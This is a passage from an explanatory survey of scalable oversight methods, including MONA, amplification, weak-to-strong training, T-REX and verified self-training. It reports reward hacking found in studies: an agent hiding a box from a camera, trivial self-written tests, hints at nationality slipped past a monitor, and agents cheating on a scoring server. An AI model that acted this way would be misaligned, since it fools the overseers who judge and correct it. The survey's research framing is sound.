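- **Boxes and a camera.** A simulated agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera's view with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, collecting the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.
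- **Tests and programs.** A language model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that has to pass them. Another model checks that each test is correct, but not that the tests cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the learner wrote correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. The MONA learner earned a lower reward but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it never saw.
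- **Loans.** A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model avoided mentioning nationality but hinted at it through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA learner's decisions did not depend on nationality.

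The researchers designed all three tasks to make cheating possible. In the programming task, they told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. The loan task also provides little evidence about the value of approval. The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the results hardly changed. The short planning horizon probably explains most of that task's results.

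The method fails if approval depends on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The learner soon began to hint at nationality again, because the hints led the frozen copy to better-scoring decisions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the original contrast in the camera task and adds several ways of learning the approval signal, as a first step towards measuring how far approval can safely depend on outcomes.

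MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A learner can still flatter the overseer in a single reply, or write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. Developers therefore need to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues think single-step cheating is often easier to detect, but acknowledge that this is a practical argument.

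The main drawback of MONA is that it loses good ideas the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rated it badly, so a learner trained with MONA would have had little reason to play it. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future systems whose cheating people might not be able to detect, and they do not recommend it for current ones.

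MONA can still do better than imitation. Suppose a chess player usually plays move A in a certain position and then wins half the time, but would win 60% of the time after move B. An imitator would play A, while a MONA learner whose approval signal reflects the player's chances of winning after each move would play B. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, if the signal is accurate and training works perfectly, the learner does at least as well as the player in every position.

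That form of approval depends on how well the overseer would finish the task, so it is little use to someone who can't do the task. Farquhar and colleagues consider it one of the safest forms but too restrictive, since people can judge many plans they could not carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful an action is if the learner carries on afterwards. An overseer who can only comment can do this as long as they can follow the plan.

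### Handing over when unsure

Another way to make a learner safer is to give it a mentor who can act in its place. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator that keeps several plausible models of its mentor. It sets the probability of each action to the lowest that any of these models assigns, and hands control to the mentor with the remaining probability.

Suppose a driving system has two models of its mentor. One predicts a 90% chance that the mentor will brake and a 10% chance that the mentor will steer, while the other predicts 60% and 40%. The system gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes 60% of the time, steers 10%, and hands over to the mentor for the remaining 30%. If either model is right, the system never takes an action by itself more often than the mentor would. So if a crash would be sufficiently unlikely with the mentor driving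 all the time, it remains unlikely with the system driving. As the system learns, the models come to agree and it hands over less often.

Other researchers have extended the idea to learners that pursue a reward. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can let an adviser act when it might otherwise make an irreversible mistake. The guarantee assumes that the adviser avoids such mistakes and at least sometimes takes the best action. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. Under certain conditions, the rate at which it asks approaches zero over time, and so does its shortfall relative to the mentor.

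All these proofs require a mentor who can supply an acceptable action when the learner doesn't know one. A mentor who can only comment can't do this. In the driving example, nobody would be able to take over during the 30% of moments when the system would hand over control. A comment after the system has acted may stop it from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't help if the car has already gone off a cliff.

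The learner could propose an action and wait for approval, so that the overseer can veto dangerous proposals. But with a thousand options, the learner may have to make hundreds of proposals, and each one gives the overseer another chance to approve something disastrous by mistake.

A guarantee based on vetoes would need two new assumptions: the learner must have something harmless to do while it waits, and the overseer must recognise every disastrous proposal. The first is reasonable for a system that writes proofs but not for a car on a motorway. The second is in doubt when the overseer can't do the task. Such a guarantee would also need a new standard of success, because existing guarantees compare the learner with its mentor, and matching a mentor who can't do the task wouldn't show that the learner can.

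### Building a stronger overseer

The choice between imitation and approval comes up again when developers use AI to strengthen the overseer. In a scheme called amplification, a person answers questions with help from the current model. Developers use the results to train the next model, which then helps the person with harder questions. The next model can learn either to imitate the answers the assisted person would give or to produce answers that the assisted person rates highly.

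Hubinger (2020) explains the attraction of imitation in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. With unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained to imitate its overseer would behave like an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Developers choose these people and their instructions, so they can at least reason about how the tree would behave.

In online debates among alignment researchers, supporters of imitation argue that nobody can tell whether the answers people would rate most highly are excellent or exploit some weakness in human judgement. The AI assistants that help the overseer have also learned to win approval, so each new round of training relies on models that are good at pleasing people. One suggested remedy is for the overseer to write an answer first, with the assistants' help, and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it. Sceptics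 reply that reading the model's answer could still change how the overseer rates it.

One reply from supporters of approval is that the assisted person may become far more capable than the model in training. The model then has the same problem as the robot with the blocks, because it can't match the person's answers and its closest imitation may be useless. Defenders of imitation suggest that the overseer could simplify the answers, as a teacher does for a child, and raise the difficulty gradually.

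Another reply is that some problems can only be solved by searching through many answers for one that looks good. If the people in the tree have to search like this, the dangers of maximising approval return. A tree of people may also be less safe than its members, since societies often do things no sensible individual would choose.

The two sides also disagree about how much performance an overseer must give up for safety. Some actions work for reasons nobody understands. An overseer who approves only what they understand will miss these, and their system may fall behind less careful competitors. But approving whatever has worked before may reward concealment. For example, a change to a computer network might seem to prevent attacks when it has actually disabled the program that detects them. Supporters of approval suggest limiting this danger with automatic filters, or with a sceptical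 judge who rejects anything they can't follow.

Hubinger expects imitation to be competitive for reasoning and decision-making but not for skills such as fine motor control. Imitation also requires people to be able to break hard problems into parts they can solve. It will not be enough if some problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. Good demonstrations don't rule out deceptive alignment, so Hubinger's proposal has the assisted overseer regularly look inside the model for signs of deception.

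One compromise is to use imitation wherever people can break a task down without much searching, and approval only for the rest. An overseer who can only comment would have to use approval for the whole task, unless help from AI makes demonstrations possible.

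## Can demonstrations be obtained when no person can perform the task?

A person using AI tools may be able to do a task that neither the person nor the tools could do separately, and a new system can learn by copying what they do together. Christiano makes this point in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* in reply to the many AI safety researchers who have shown little interest in imitation because it seems useless for tasks that nobody can do. Their reasoning is that a perfect copy of a chess player plays no better than the player.

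On Arbital, Christiano applies the idea to a robot. One AI system first learns basic movements. A person then directs that system through a complex task, and a second system learns to combine the movements by training on a record of the session. The person needs a plan for the task but doesn't need to know how to control the robot's joints. Hopper's overseers could have used this method only if some system had already learned the movements that make up a backflip.

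AI tools can also help people give demonstrations that the learner can follow. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects stars, which the learner can't do. A learner imitating the player may chase stars it can't catch and score very few points. The player can fix this by ignoring the stars and showing another way to score. In harder cases, the player could give an AI-controlled character instructions such as "move to point X". Christiano suspects that imitation can make full use of all available AI abilities, but calls this a big open question.

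### Two rounds of iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification, which repeats this process so that each improvement in the learner lets the person demonstrate harder work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can keep track of every detail of such a network, but a person can judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

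Suppose the network writes 10,000 lines a day. People start by marking single lines, and the learner trains to copy their answers. In the first round, a person decides whether a block of 100 lines shows an attack by having the learner check each line and then looking at the 100 answers. The learner then trains on many such blocks and decisions until it can judge a block in one step.

In the second round, the question covers the whole day. The person has the learner check each of the 100 blocks and again decides from the answers. The learner trains on these decisions until it can judge a day's log directly. It has now learned a task that no person could have demonstrated alone, although nobody had to consider more than 100 answers at once. A third round would cover a million lines.

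All this works only if people can split the task into parts that they or the learner can already do, and can combine the answers. An attack might consist of a login from a new address, a changed setting and a large download, each in a different block. Each line looks harmless, so the learner clears every line and every block, and the person clears the day. To catch the attack, someone has to think to ask how the three events fit together.

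The split does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of the learner do even 10% better than one, it can still learn something from their combined answer. But errors accumulate across lines, so the person's method of combining answers has to tolerate some mistakes. If the learner is right about 99% of lines, it will get all 100 lines right in only about 37% of blocks.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The learner did almost as well as one trained on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the results, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of right answers. But a program did all the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments provide no evidence that people can split up realistic tasks.

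As long as the learner imitates the assisted person, nobody has to rate finished work. The person still has to judge which partial answers to trust and how much each one matters. When comparing two designs for a transit system, for example, they must weigh the cost against the disruption from building it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use the assisted person's judgements as a reward, which would bring back training on approval and its dangers.

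### Learning from a weaker supervisor's mistakes

Another approach is to train on flawed answers and hope that the learner does better than its examples. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

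PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A negative result means that the student did worse than its supervisor.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. On the third task, predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Reward models do this task, so the result is discouraging for training them from unreliable comments.

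A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a good deal about the task from ordinary text, and the supervisor's flawed answers mainly show it which abilities to use. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines this in terms of complementary knowledge. For example, a student that would score 60% alone may know things that a supervisor scoring 70% doesn't, so it might reach 75% after training.

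Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of snapshots of language models at different stages of their initial training. Early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, and later ones succeeded. For a simplified model that starts close enough to the right solution, they also prove that

pull towards the right solution ≥ μD² − φD,

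where D is the distance still to go, μ depends on the task and φ measures the supervisor's bias. The right-hand side is positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, the guaranteed improvement ends at a distance of 0.2, and a larger supply of equally biased answers does not change that.

Training on too many flawed answers can even do harm, because a student that fits them perfectly reproduces every mistake. When the gap between the models was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall during its first pass through the training data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise favours an intermediate number of examples. Burns and colleagues made the student copy fewer mistakes by also rewarding it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest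 supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made little difference on some tasks and worsened results on others.

### When the student does worse than its supervisor

Overseers of very capable systems will often face unfamiliar work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label distorted ones. A student trained on those labels ended up worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student starts with the examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. RAVEN beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, but supervisors that make the same mistake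 will also agree, so the student can still start from wrong labels.

*Trust Functions* (2026) instead discards the supervisor's answers that are probably wrong. A small network learns to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether an answer is right. In general knowledge, mathematics and chess, students trained on the remaining answers did about as well as students trained on correct answers. But the network first needs related questions with known answers, and a human overseer has no comparable internal activity for the network to read.

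AI agents did much better than people at improving the training method in a 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming results worse.

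These agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions to a server that scored each set against the correct answers. Nobody could run such a server for a task without known answers. Some agents cheated, for example by ignoring the supervisor and choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

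Weak-to-strong training still needs an overseer whose answers are better than guesses. Nobody has to comment on the learner's work during training, but someone has to check afterwards whether the learner avoids the overseer's mistakes. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why learners may find it harder to avoid these mistakes when the overseers are people rather than small models. The learners in their experiments had already been trained on text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text exists for a task beyond human ability. Human mistakes may also be especially easy for future models to copy, because those models will have learned so much about how people think.

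### From easy tasks to hard ones

People who cannot do a hard task can often demonstrate an easier version of it correctly. This avoids flawed examples, but the learner then has to apply what it learned to harder tasks. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how far such learning transfers. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels and trained models on one level at a time.

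Training on one level of difficulty mostly helped only with neighbouring levels. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest level helped with other easy questions, but results worsened quickly from about the middle of the scale. When the gap in difficulty was large, models sometimes did worse than before training. An earlier study by Hase and colleagues had found that easy examples worked almost as well as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suggest that such studies relied too much on human ideas of difficulty, which barely matched how difficult the questions were for models. If so, an overseer cannot assume that examples they find easy will also be easy for the model.

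Kordi and colleagues trained only on demonstrations, and other methods may generalize better to harder problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training models on 802 easier problems with several methods. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on harder problems, and reinforcement learning did best. But *POPE* (2026) reports that when easier problems were added to the training set for reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on hard problems at first, then levelled off below a model trained on hard problems alone.

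Reward models trained on easy tasks might also work on harder ones. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which they did, even though models trained on easy demonstrations did not always generalise this way. People could then comment on easy work and use the reward model to evaluate hard work. Training on the hard work would still rely on comments, but these would come from the reward model, and people could not check them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers who rely on generalisation to hard-to-supervise tasks have to predict how it will turn out, because they cannot measure the result directly.

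### Ranking poor demonstrations

Even bad attempts can teach a learner what good work would look like, if someone ranks them. Suppose three robots walk 1, 2 and 3 metres before falling over, and the overseer ranks the longest walk highest. A learner that copies the best attempt will walk about 3 metres. But a reward model may learn from the ranking that longer walks are better, and it would then score a 100-metre walk above all three. A learner that practises using these scores can improve beyond the attempts it has seen.

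*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces a version of this called T-REX. It fits a reward model to the rankings with the same Bradley-Terry formula that Hopper's overseers used, then trains the learner on that reward. For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs and ranked them by their true scores. The table compares the best of three T-REX training runs with a method that copies the demonstrations.

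| Game | Best demonstration | Copying | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and failed completely in Hero. Its success in Q*bert was partly luck. The reward model predicted scores poorly, but the learner found a repeatable trick, not shown in any demonstration, for making an enemy jump off the edge. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games without a decisive result. This resembles the earlier Pong player, which just batted the ball back and forth.

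T-REX still needs comments, since a ranking is a comment, but it collects them all before the learner starts to practise. The overseer needs some attempts to rank, which can come from beginners or from programs, and must be able to tell which are better. When Brown and colleagues paid people online to compare the Atari demonstrations, their combined verdicts were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In tests on Hopper, it still worked well when up to about 15% of the comparisons were wrong at random. However, an overseer who consistently prefers the wrong thing would teach the reward model to extrapolate in the wrong direction.

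Sometimes no person has to rank the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also ordered demonstrations by when a learning program had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. On most of the simulated movement tasks, this worked about as well as the true ranking. The assumption is reasonable for a program that is improving at the task, but the program must already have a training signal to improve from, which in this experiment was the true reward.

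### Turning verified attempts into demonstrations

A learner can also produce its own demonstrations if a machine can check its work. The learner makes many attempts, the machine discards the failures, and the learner trains on the successes before trying again. The attempts can include second answers written after a critique. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by searching for better moves than its network first suggested and training the network on what it found. The rules of the game determined who had won. Amplification has no such outside standard, which Christiano and colleagues see as the main difference between it and this kind of search.

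Formal proof suits the method well. Suppose a learner makes 100 attempts at each of 1,000 theorems, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Lean will confirm proofs of about 630 theorems, and those proofs become demonstrations. If training on them raises the success rate to 5%, the next round will produce proofs of about 994. Nobody has to know how to prove any of the theorems. A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis could become an example for later models in the same way.

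The first successes are the hardest to get, because there is nothing to copy if every attempt fails. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that adding very easy problems did not help, and that the learner needed problems of a suitable intermediate difficulty. These problems must also be of the right kind. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that almost completely mastered one family of puzzles after practising on a related family. Practice on another family of similar difficulty left it with a low success rate. On a harder family, the researchers gave partial credit for each test passed, but the model never produced a complete solution. In mathematics, a person or an AI system would have to find easier theorems that lead towards the hard one.

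The machine takes over the commenting, but people still have to state the problem correctly, including what counts as success, and choose a checker they can trust. Ordinary software tests are less reliable than Lean because they check only some of the ways a program can fail. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies training in which wrong programs pass the tests and earn a reward, and finds the problem in all three model families it examines.

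For a safety assessment, the learner would have to rely on a judge instead of a checker. Suppose 1% of its attempts are sound, and the judge accepts all of the sound attempts and 5% of the flawed ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge would accept 100 sound ones and 495 flawed ones. About 83% of the new demonstrations would contain mistakes that this judge overlooks, and the learner would train to repeat them.
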